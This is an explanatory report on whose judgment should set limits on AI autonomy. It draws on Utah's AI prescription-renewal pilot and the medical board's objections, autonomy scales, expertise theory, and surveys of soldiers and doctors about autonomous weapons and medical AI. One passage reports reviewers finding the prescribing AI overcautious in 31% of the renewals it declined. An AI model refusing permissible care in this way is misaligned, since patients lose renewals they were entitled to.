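# Whose judgment should count most when deciding how much autonomy to grant AI

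## What is being decided, and who claims the decision?

AI autonomy is the extent to which an AI system may choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. An autonomy limit is a rule that sets the most an AI system may do alone in a given field or task. A hospital might let software draft a prescription but not send it, and an air force might let a weapon track a target but not fire. Soldiers, doctors, pilots and software engineers often say that they should set these limits because they are the practitioners, the people who do the work in which the AI would act. Companies, regulators, politicians and patients also have claims, some of which do not rest on expertise.

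A public dispute in Utah involved most of these parties. In January 2026 a chatbot made by the health technology company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for residents of the state, a task that the law ordinarily reserves for licensed professionals. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. On 20 April eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical board, eight doctors and three physician assistants, called for the scheme to be suspended immediately. In its letter the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after the system went live, and cited its members' decades of medical experience. The state refused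 the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the state's licensing division and its AI policy office thanked the board for its expertise and pointed out that its role was advisory.

### Three decisions under one name

There are three questions to decide here, and a person could sensibly answer them differently. Both letters treat them as a single question, whether the pilot should go on.

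One decision is how much autonomy to allow AI across the whole field. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws restrict prescribing to licensed medical professionals. Under those laws, an AI may not prescribe on its own. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an office that can temporarily waive such rules in any industry. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills that would change the limit itself by formally licensing AI medical services.

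Another decision is whether to approve a particular system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers one company for twelve months and 192 listed drugs. It excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and any change to a patient's treatment. The agreement states that it grants only regulatory relief and does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI. But the company needed that relief, so in practice the agreement is a permission.

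The remaining decision is whether to rely on the AI for a particular patient's renewal. During the opening phase, Doctronic's own physicians made that decision every time. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case; at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Reviewers thought the AI was overcautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company, though the state has since begun an independent review. Even if accurate, such figures are relevant mainly to the approval, because a pharmacist cannot tell from them whether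 a particular renewal is doubtful.

Aviation and US weapons policy divide decisions in the same way. A pilot who hands the cruise phase to the autopilot relies on a system that a regulator has certified under rules someone else wrote. US weapons policy separates a standing directive, a senior review of each covered weapon and a commander's decision to use it. Each decision also requires different knowledge. Relying on the AI for one patient requires knowledge of that patient, while approving it requires test results and some skill in reading them. Setting a limit for the whole field involves weighing harms to some people against benefits to others, including people who cannot easily see a doctor, and it is far from obvious that clinical training settles how to weigh them.

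A series of individual approvals can also shift the limit for a whole field without anyone having voted on that limit. By October 2026 Utah had four medical AI pilots: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's terms forbid its AI from writing a patient's first prescription, but Nolla Health's AI may write one for acne, under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

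### Degrees of autonomy

Automation is broader than autonomy. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as any function that a person used to perform and a device now performs independently. An autopilot holding a set altitude is automation with very little autonomy, because the pilot chose the altitude.

The most common way to grade autonomy is by the person's role in the action. With a human in the loop, the AI cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the AI acts and nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines the military versions of these categories by who selects the target. A guided missile that steers itself to a target chosen by its operator still counts as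 human in the loop, although no one controls it after launch. The label therefore depends on which action is being classified, since a system may need a person to choose the target but do everything after that without one.

Doctronic's agreement reduces physician review as the number of patients grows. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, which is a human in the loop. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. Neither of the later phases is quite a human on the loop, since the physician may review a renewal after the patient already has the pills. The pharmacist is best placed to stop a renewal in time. Pharmacists can see that it came from an AI and may refer it to a Doctronic physician.

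Engineers have finer scales. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses ten levels, adapted from a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s. The right-hand column below gives rough equivalents in human-in-the-loop terms.

| Level | What the computer does | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Manual work |
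| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Human in the loop |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Human on the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
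| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

More usefully, they split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying the decision out. In Doctronic's opening phase, gathering and analysis are highly automated, because the AI takes the history and checks for drug interactions more or less alone, while the decision sits at level 5. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". The physicians judged each renewal on information that the AI had collected, so the agreement figures above are weak evidence about anything it failed to ask.

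Driving has a scale of its own, from the standards body SAE International. At level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings. At level 1 the car helps with steering or with speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it asks. A level 4 car needs no such rescue within its set conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. The last step adds no independence from the driver, only more places in which the car has it. Doctronic's final phase would look more like level 4 than level 5, as the AI would mostly act alone but only for listed drugs and uncomplicated patients. (The Human Agency Scale, a more recent instrument, starts from the worker's side and grades how much human involvement a task should keep.)

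### The claimants

Practitioners have been the most vocal party in Utah. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June in favour of preserving physician oversight. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. But there are practitioners on the other side too, so anyone who proposes to follow the doctors has to say which ones. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, is a physician, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied to the board that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of the safeguards they suggested.

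Employers, or commanders in an army, decide whether the people under them will work with an AI system at all. Two large Utah health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have agreed to take part in the state's experiment. Developers, the companies that build the AI, decide a good deal before anyone else is asked. Doctronic approached the state, drafted the safety protocol that became part of the agreement, and supplies the physicians who check the results.

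Regulators claim an expertise that competes with the clinicians'. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, an official of the AI policy office argued that the Department of Commerce sets and revises the boundaries between professions all the time. That experience is relevant, but it is not the same as understanding the work those boundaries divide. Legislators made the waiver possible. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law, invoked the principle of "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, meaning that automation should support human judgment and not replace it. That principle is hard to reconcile with a final phase in which no doctor would see most renewals.

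Affected parties are the people whose interests the AI's actions touch, whether or not they use it. Here they are patients, and in other fields they include passengers and civilians. They usually claim standing, meaning that their judgment should count whatever their expertise. The general public has a weaker interest of the same sort, as voters, taxpayers and possible future patients. Members of the public rarely write letters themselves, so organisations write on their behalf. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with more than a million members and supporters, backed the board's call for suspension.

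### Consultation, veto and last word

All of these parties want a say, which can mean any of three different powers. A party with a right to consultation must get a hearing, but the decider may then do the opposite of what it advises. A party with a veto can stop something but not start it. A party with the last word can settle the matter either way, even if everyone else objects.

The board had at most a right to be consulted, and the consultation came late. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told ABC News that the state's message was "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." In June, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), Smith had to ask whether the board even had the authority to propose a working group. Another member, James Sutton, remarked that the effort had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it. Since then, the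 AI policy office has set up a joint working group with the board, and in a slide presentation, *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The board is now consulted earlier, when its advice is more useful, but it is still only consulted.

Parties other than the medical board do have vetoes in the scheme. In the opening phase, the reviewing physician can block any single renewal. A patient can insist on a human reviewer. The agreement lets either the developer or the AI policy office end the whole pilot at any time and for any reason, so the developer has a veto that the medical board lacks. The office has the final say on the pilot and can modify or cancel it. It also judges when the AI has proved safe enough to move to the next phase, and the review protocol lists what to measure but doesn't set a passing score. The legislature ranks above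 the office and could end the agreement by changing the law.

### The claim under test

The practitioners' claim comes in three strengths:

1. Practitioners must be heard before anyone sets an autonomy limit or approves a system.
2. Practitioners' view should weigh more than that of any other party, so that whoever decides needs an unusually good reason to depart from it.
3. Practitioners should decide.

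The three claims lead to different outcomes when people disagree. Suppose practitioners say no and everyone else says yes. If practitioners have only a claim to be heard, the project may go ahead once they have spoken. If they have a claim to the greatest weight, it may go ahead only if the case for it is strong enough to overcome their objection. If they have a claim to decide, the project stops.

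In much of its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board makes only the mildest of these claims, that people with medical backgrounds should review every proposal beforehand. By recommending immediate suspension, it leans towards claiming the greatest weight. The state refused on the grounds that a licensed physician reviews every refill in the opening phase, so the pilot already meets the ordinary standard of care. That is a reasonable answer, but it applies only during the opening phase. Whyte demands physician oversight of clinical decisions, which concerns reliance on the AI in single cases and leaves open who should write the law. One can hold that doctors should decide about each patient but need only be heard about the limit for the field. An argument that succeeds for one of the three decisions does not automatically apply to the others.

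The idea that the people closest to the domain should have the greatest say is also ambiguous, because closeness can mean skill, responsibility for the result, or exposure to harm. The relevant skill is contributory expertise, the ability to do the job well as opposed to talking competently about it. In Utah, the board's clinicians have that skill, while the patients who take the drugs are exposed to the harm. It is less clear who is responsible. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating its service and leaves an injured patient's legal remedies intact. The licensing division, for its part, promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Yet the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, as the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello observed in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous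 AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since listed clearer liability terms among its changes to the pilot.

An airline pilot is unusual among practitioners in being close in every sense. The pilot has the skill, answers for the flight and sits in the same aircraft as the passengers. An infantry soldier is nearly as close, but nearby civilians share the danger and have no part in the decision. A doctor does not take the medicine they prescribe, and the operator of a distant drone may run no physical risk.

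## Why might the people who do the work know best?

Practitioners make their strongest case when they argue from what they know. People who do a job learn where its manuals and protocols are wrong. They learn which mistakes they can undo. An engineer can reverse a bad change to a website in minutes, but may never recover customer records deleted without a backup. Practitioners also know what nobody can see when a decision is made, and so how far to trust a confident report. And they know what happens when a tool fails, because they have to carry on without it, as a pilot has to fly the aircraft when the autopilot disconnects.

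A developer who does not know which errors are reversible cannot sensibly decide which actions an AI should need permission for. Much of this knowledge exists only in the heads of the people who use it, so the developer cannot look it up.

### Sheep farmers and radioactive fallout

The best-known example comes from sheep farming. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and its scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. Six years later, 150 farms were still under restriction.

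Wynne (1992) interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* and traced what had gone wrong. The scientists had based their model on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium chemically so that plants cannot absorb it. The hills are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and keeps passing through the grass into the sheep. The farmers did not know the chemistry, but they had other knowledge that the scientists needed. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination, the scientists spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open land would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trials for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. Hill farms have so little of this grass that one farmer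 said it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm later breeding. The officials had not recognised that a farm could not easily undo this mistake.

The farmers had less expertise on where the caesium came from. Many blamed Sellafield, the nearby nuclear plant, while scientists insisted that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. Officials later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. So the farmers' suspicion was reasonable, and the scientists had been too confident. But the farmers suspected Sellafield largely because of its history of secrecy, which had little to do with their skill with sheep.

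### Experts without certificates

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, made this case central to a general theory of who should contribute to technical decisions that affect the public. They begin with what they call the problem of legitimacy, which is that officials who rely only on the best expert advice invite public opposition, while those who consult as widely as possible risk paralysis. Since the 1970s, sociologists had argued for wider participation by showing that formally qualified scientists are not the only people with relevant knowledge. Collins and Evans accept that, but think it creates a problem of extension, because once people without formal qualifications can participate, it is unclear why participation should stop short of including everyone.

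"The Third Wave of Science Studies" would limit participation in technical decisions to people with relevant experience. It distinguishes contributory expertise, the skill to do the work itself, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do it. A sociologist might gain interactional expertise by studying a group of physicists for a long time. The Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep but could not talk to radiation scientists in the scientists' terms, which helps explain why they had so little influence. Only one side needs to be able to follow the other, so the scientists could have learned enough about farming to use what the farmers knew. AIDS activists in San Francisco had to learn the language of the science before researchers let them into discussions of clinical trials.

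Collins and Evans dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because they consider the farmers experts, though few in number and uncertified. By the same reasoning, certified people have no special authority outside their specialism, so a physicist is no more an expert on sheep than anyone else. Experience alone is not enough either, since a person can spend years lying in bed in the morning without becoming an expert at it. Long service therefore does not prove that a soldier's or a nurse's judgment should count more. They must have learned something from it that outsiders have not and that helps answer the question.

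### The technical part and the political part

Collins and Evans then separate expertise from political rights. They imagine that a group of London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained an owner's stake in the outcome, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge of sheep. In the political part of a decision, which concerns preferences and priorities, people take part because they have a stake, and they can vote, answer a survey or send a solicitor. In the technical part, which concerns facts about the world, people take part on merit and must do so in person, because nobody can exercise a skill by proxy. If that is right, an opinion poll of doctors mostly treats them as stakeholders. They use their skill when they work through a particular system and its likely failures.

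Caudill (2020) explains in *Expertise in Political Contexts* that the separation is partly meant to keep hidden political agendas out of public controversies. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) hold in *Expertise revisited II* that in a democracy the political part should always take priority. Politicians may reject expert advice, but they may not pretend that it does not exist or misrepresent how strongly the experts agree. For practitioners, that amounts to a right to be heard and to have what they said reported honestly, but a right to decide would need a further argument.

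Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and policy, objected to separating the technical from the political, arguing in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that the line between them is one of the things people fight over. Jasanoff and Simmet support this view in *No Funeral Bells* (2020) by arguing that choosing which facts matter is already a value judgment. Wynne makes a similar complaint about how his own case study has been used. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), he argues that disputes of this kind are less about who may help answer the experts' question than about whether it is the right question.

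Who knows best depends partly on what the AI is compared with. In Utah's prescription pilot, whether the AI is safe enough to renew prescriptions depends on what would happen without it. If the patient's own doctor would carefully review the prescription, clinicians know most about that alternative. If the patient would fail to get an appointment and run out of pills, patients without a doctor know a good deal that clinicians may not.

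Collins and colleagues answer by distinguishing setting the question, which is political, from working out which kinds of expertise it needs, which is technical. British officials framed their problem as one of radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation. Had they framed it as sheep farming on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have belonged in the discussion from the start, and leaving them out was a technical mistake. But Collins and colleagues also accept that experts cannot always be relied on to choose the right experts, and propose adding suitably informed social scientists to the group that chooses, which concedes a good deal to Jasanoff. The distinction still holds, because buying a farm does not give anyone expertise in sheep, but it cannot by itself settle who belongs on which side.

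### A mistake on a ridgeline

Soldiers' arguments about autonomous weapons often rest on combat experience. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) starts from his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

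Ramos concludes that in close ground combat AI should inform the decision to kill but never make it. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But on a city street, a soldier has to infer from context whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that AI only computes and does not make that kind of judgment.

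The firefight is good evidence of how targeting goes wrong. All the reports agreed, and the platoon still fired on the wrong location. Their agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see an enemy. An engineer who programmed a machine to treat three matching reports as three independent confirmations could reproduce the error, and a veteran is well placed to warn against that. The firefight also suggests that a skilled person's approval offers little protection when that person relies on the same reports as everyone else.

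The battle is much weaker evidence that a machine should not decide, because no machine took part to compare with the humans. Ramos grants that AI combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. The mistake was about who was where, which seems closer to a problem for sensors than to reading a child's intentions. The example of the child is a better argument, but it is hypothetical, and only tests of real systems could show how they handle it. Ramos relies on other people's commentary for the limits of AI, including an essay on what AI can and cannot know. He also says that AI "structurally" cannot replace a human in such fighting, but no single battle could establish that about every future system.

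The error does not count in favour of machines either, because we cannot infer how often a machine would err from how often soldiers do. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately and thinks rationally, and Ramos's account of himself supports this. But Marta Bo, in a reply to Heller, disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people.

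Others with military experience draw the opposite conclusion. In *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that such weapons can improve compliance with the laws of war when experienced operators use them, and that a ban would be counterproductive. Some of the disagreement between Deptula and Ramos, who fought on the ground, may reflect their different work, since Ramos too thinks autonomy has better prospects in the air.

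### Knowledge of the task, the system and the effects

Deciding how far an AI may act alone requires knowledge of the task, the AI system and the effects on other people. Practitioners have a clear advantage only in knowledge of the task. Jasanoff observed that a qualification marks what an expert does not know as well as what they do (Social Science Space, 2022).

Knowledge of the system includes how its developer trained and tested it, how often it fails and on which cases, and whether an update will change its behaviour. A doctor who uses it every day may notice habits that the developer missed. But the doctor sees only some of the cases, and serious faults can be rare. If a fault affected one renewal in 10,000, a doctor who checked 250 renewals would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing it. Developers and independent testers can run far more cases, although developers may not know which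 failures would matter in a clinic. Practitioners' skill at the task therefore does not guarantee that they judge AI's abilities accurately, and the accuracy of their judgments should be tested.

Demonstrations can mislead people who lack this knowledge. Collins and Evans describe two from 1984. Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. The board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that the wagon under the flask had no wheels and that the rails stopped at the point of impact. Wheels or further rails could have made the crash worse. In California, NASA and the US aviation regulator crashed a Boeing 720 filled with a kerosene designed to reduce fires. Fire destroyed most of the aircraft, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Experts noted that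 the crash was more severe than planned and that some passengers could have escaped. Like those viewers, a surgeon or an infantry officer watching a demonstration of AI may be impressed or alarmed without being able to assess the conditions of the test.

Practitioners see only some of the effects their work has on other people. A doctor doesn't meet the patients who give up trying to get an appointment. A soldier may never learn what happened to a family after the unit moved on. In Cumbria the ban existed to protect people who ate lamb, and the farmers couldn't judge the danger to those people from knowing how sheep graze. The people affected know some of these effects at first hand, and researchers who collect records from many places can find others that no individual would notice.

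### When the task changes

Even knowledge of the task can go out of date, because AI changes the task. When software drafts a prescription, the doctor's work shifts from choosing a drug to checking a choice, and years of choosing may not make someone good at checking. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes AI spreading into a much wider range of military operations than earlier autonomous systems covered, and cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war through a military system called Maven. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington said people may be unable to verify targets as fast as AI produces them. Checking targets at that speed is a different job from leading a patrol in 2009, when Ramos was weighing reports from men he knew.

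Soldiers who do the new job will learn things about it that neither veterans nor developers know. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on teams of soldiers and machines, suggests that working so closely with AI may expose soldiers to new kinds of moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that rapid progress is a major problem for any regulation based on current technology, and soldiers' advice will become outdated for the same reason. A soldier's statement that AI cannot tell a rifle from a broom may be wrong after the next update, while a statement that enemy fighters hide among civilians will probably stay true for much longer.

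Old knowledge can also hold up well in a new situation. Chernobyl's fallout surprised everyone in Cumbria, but the farmers' knowledge remained useful because the sheep and the grass behaved as they always had. The scientists' model failed because it was based on clay soil and they applied it to peat. Similarly, an experienced practitioner is still a good guide to the parts of a job that AI hasn't changed. People who now do the job with the AI are the ones to ask about the rest.

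## How much AI autonomy do soldiers, clinicians and pilots say they would accept?

Surveys have found, roughly, that soldiers and doctors mostly welcome AI that helps them and become warier as it takes over more of their decisions, but their questions differ a great deal. Researchers have asked soldiers whether they would trust an autonomous weapon, or go to war beside one. A large survey of American doctors dealt mainly with software that summarises research and drafts notes. Airline pilots have expressed their views largely through their unions.

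### Soldiers and the use of force

In early 2019, more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24, said how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission" (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020, *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*). About 94% were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with a robot if a human operator controlled its every function, and about 87% if it could carry out some preprogrammed functions by itself but stayed under human control. The figure dropped to 51.7% for a third kind of robot, which could make preprogrammed decisions to use force within set areas. A fourth kind could use force independently, which matches the usual definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Only 13.2% were fully willing to serve with it, but that was not much lower than the 15.8% who were fully willing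 to serve with the third.

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a majority would not deploy with the fourth robot, but their figures fall slightly short of that. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force, or about 47% overall. There is a majority only if the undecided count as unwilling. In a note on the third robot, Galliott and Wyatt similarly include unsure army trainees among those who "expressed discomfort". It seems wrong to treat indecision as refusal, because an undecided trainee might accept the robot after a good demonstration or reject it after a bad one.

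Willingness to deploy fell most between the second robot and the third, which was the first that could use force. So the trainees may have objected more to machines using force than to machines acting alone. Asking about an equally independent robot that only carried supplies would have helped to separate these two objections. A few trainees seem to have disliked the idea of any robot. Twenty-seven were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy even when a human controlled everything, although Australian forces already use remote-controlled gun turrets.

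Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, separates the effect of autonomy from that of purpose with a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several features of a described case to measure how much each one changes people's answers. In October 2023, senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the country draws its generals and admirals, read about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved and who regulated it. Each officer read nine versions and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5.

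Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is the midpoint between distrust and trust. Technology over which a person kept some control averaged 0.68, fully autonomous technology averaged 0.59, and manually operated technology fell in between. So the officers wanted a human involved, but did not want as much human control as possible. Full autonomy lowered the average from about 3.7 to about 3.4 on the original scale, which is a real difference, but the officers still leaned towards trusting fully autonomous technology.

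Those averages cover every purpose, from relaying messages to bombing, but the officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) and for protection (0.66) than for strikes. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by 0.12. This supports both readings of the Australian answers, because the officers disliked full autonomy in general and disliked it more for strikes.

In written comments, one officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable", while another would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is". The two might well have given the same rating, but the first would presumably relax an autonomy limit once the test results were good enough, while test results would make much less difference to the second.

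Soldiers who have trained in the field disagree just as widely. Between December 2023 and September 2024, researchers at the US Army's armaments centre surveyed soldiers, mostly American, online and after live exercises (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*). They asked 88 of the soldiers for written advice to engineers who develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Some said they would never use such a weapon. Others would accept one only if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and others would let AI identify, target and attack by itself. As in Lushenko's experiment, the soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for tasks such as surveillance and detecting targets.

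### The last word over what?

Officers who want a human in control may not all mean the same thing by it, which is a particular difficulty in the Finnish evidence. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 who replied, 69% of those invited, came from every branch of the armed forces and from the Border Guard, and had typically served for ten to fifteen years. They rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale and could explain their answers. They were to assume that each use was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which ruled out two common reasons for saying no.

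Officers responded to the statement that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers. Many said that AI should not make decisions for humans, especially about lethal force, but some made exceptions. One argument was that AI could order an action just as well as a person if there is practically no alternative. Another suggestion was that AI could give orders to autonomous machines but not to people. An officer with this view may accept machines that fight, as long as they don't command soldiers.

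Turunen and Keinonen say the officers strongly support AI in demanding military tasks as long as a human stays on the loop, able to interrupt the system. But many of the replies they describe seem closer to a human in the loop, with AI supporting decisions and a person always having the last word. The two arrangements differ greatly in combat, because a person who must approve every shot sets the pace of the fighting, whereas someone who can only interrupt has to notice a mistake before the weapon fires.

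Turunen and Keinonen loosen the requirement further by arguing that the decision remains with a human because a commander always decides whether to use an AI-operated weapon. By that reasoning, a weapon could choose its own targets for hours after launch and the decision would still count as human. An officer who wrote that responsibility for lethal force must always lie with a human might accept this or be appalled by it. The answers support keeping people involved, but they don't show whether people should approve the weapon, the mission or each attack.

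The officers were clearer about opposing a blanket restriction than about what they wanted. In response to another statement, which proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring, several said this would deliberately weaken Finland's own forces. Officers argued for setting limits case by case, according to reliability, security and usefulness. By autumn 2025 most replies were in favour of using AI as widely as possible. The main argument was that restrictions would give an advantage to an adversary who ignored them. An officer could accept this argument, which is more about Russia than about AI, without having become more confident that the technology works.

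Turunen and Keinonen believe that American officers reason in the same way, and cite Lushenko's earlier writing on the survey. Lushenko's experiment offers little support for this. The scenarios varied which other countries had adopted the technology, but the officers' trust did not clearly differ between adoption by China and Russia and adoption by allies such as France. Some officers wrote that they felt less confident when adversaries had it, and one worried that China might have developed counters. An officer can still think that a rival's weapon makes it necessary to build one's own without trusting the technology more.

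### What soldiers ask for first

Soldiers' acceptance also depends on how well the system works and whom it harms. In Lushenko's experiment, going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, while going from shared control to full autonomy lowered it by 0.09. If the two effects add together, these officers would trust a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about as much as a moderately precise one under shared control, which suggests that many of them would trade some control for precision.

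Civilian deaths had a much larger effect. Going from the lowest toll to the highest cut trust by 0.31 and brought the average down to 0.47, just below the midpoint. The size of this effect depends on how extreme the scenarios were, so it doesn't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about autonomy. One officer described distrusting a system that might cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties while saving at most two soldiers. The same officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, a trade-off that civilians might judge differently.

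The Australian trainees had similar priorities. When they rated possible risks, 86% called targeting accuracy important and 83% called safety important. Loss of human control came next at 75.5%, compared with 59.4% for accountability problems. Between 83% and 89% thought it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to their own forces, allies and civilians. Fewer than 12% gave much weight to reducing harm to enemy combatants, although the laws of war protect enemy soldiers who surrender or are wounded.

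In the US Army survey, soldiers wanted a weapon to tell friend from foe with at least 90% accuracy, and some demanded 100%. A smaller group said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report, and their answers averaged 70% to 80%. These figures don't necessarily conflict. Only 22 soldiers completed the main questionnaire on confidence and 10 completed a pilot version, and they were considering several stages of an attack, some of which come well before anyone fires. Confidence is also different from accuracy. An AI that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time only if its developers have calibrated it properly, so a soldier who sets a threshold of 80% is relying on their calibration.

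The soldiers seemed aware of the problem. They wanted an emergency stop, and they wanted to know how a system distinguishes friend from foe, how often it had failed on similar missions and at what range it is safe. Decision-makers most wanted to try the weapon themselves in difficult conditions, and then to hear from soldiers who had. Mezzacappa and colleagues add that commanders also need test results from disinterested third parties. Much of this is knowledge that people don't get from doing the job. Soldiers also had practical worries about batteries, weather and lost network connections, and a soldier who rejects a weapon for those reasons might be just as likely to reject it with a human in the loop.

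The officers in Lushenko's study wanted outside supervision too. International regulation raised their trust in a weapon by 0.09 over no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. One officer trusted American oversight but still wanted international oversight to ensure that AI use followed international law. The officers' greater trust in weapons regulated by outsiders suggests that they didn't think soldiers alone should set the limits. But Lushenko points out that regulation may also protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong, so the officers' motives may have been partly self-interested.

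### Doctors and the tools they already use

Doctors have more everyday experience of AI than most soldiers had when researchers questioned them. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covers 1,692 American physicians who responded between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The association calls AI "augmented intelligence" to suggest that it supports doctors and does not replace them. The association represents physicians and campaigns for their oversight of AI, so it is not a neutral pollster, but it publishes enough detail for readers to check its headline findings.

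The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), a press release about the survey, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Only 72% said they currently used any of the 17 kinds of AI tool listed in the survey. The association reached 81% by adding the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The increase from 38% to 72% is still very large, though the list of tools was shorter in earlier years.

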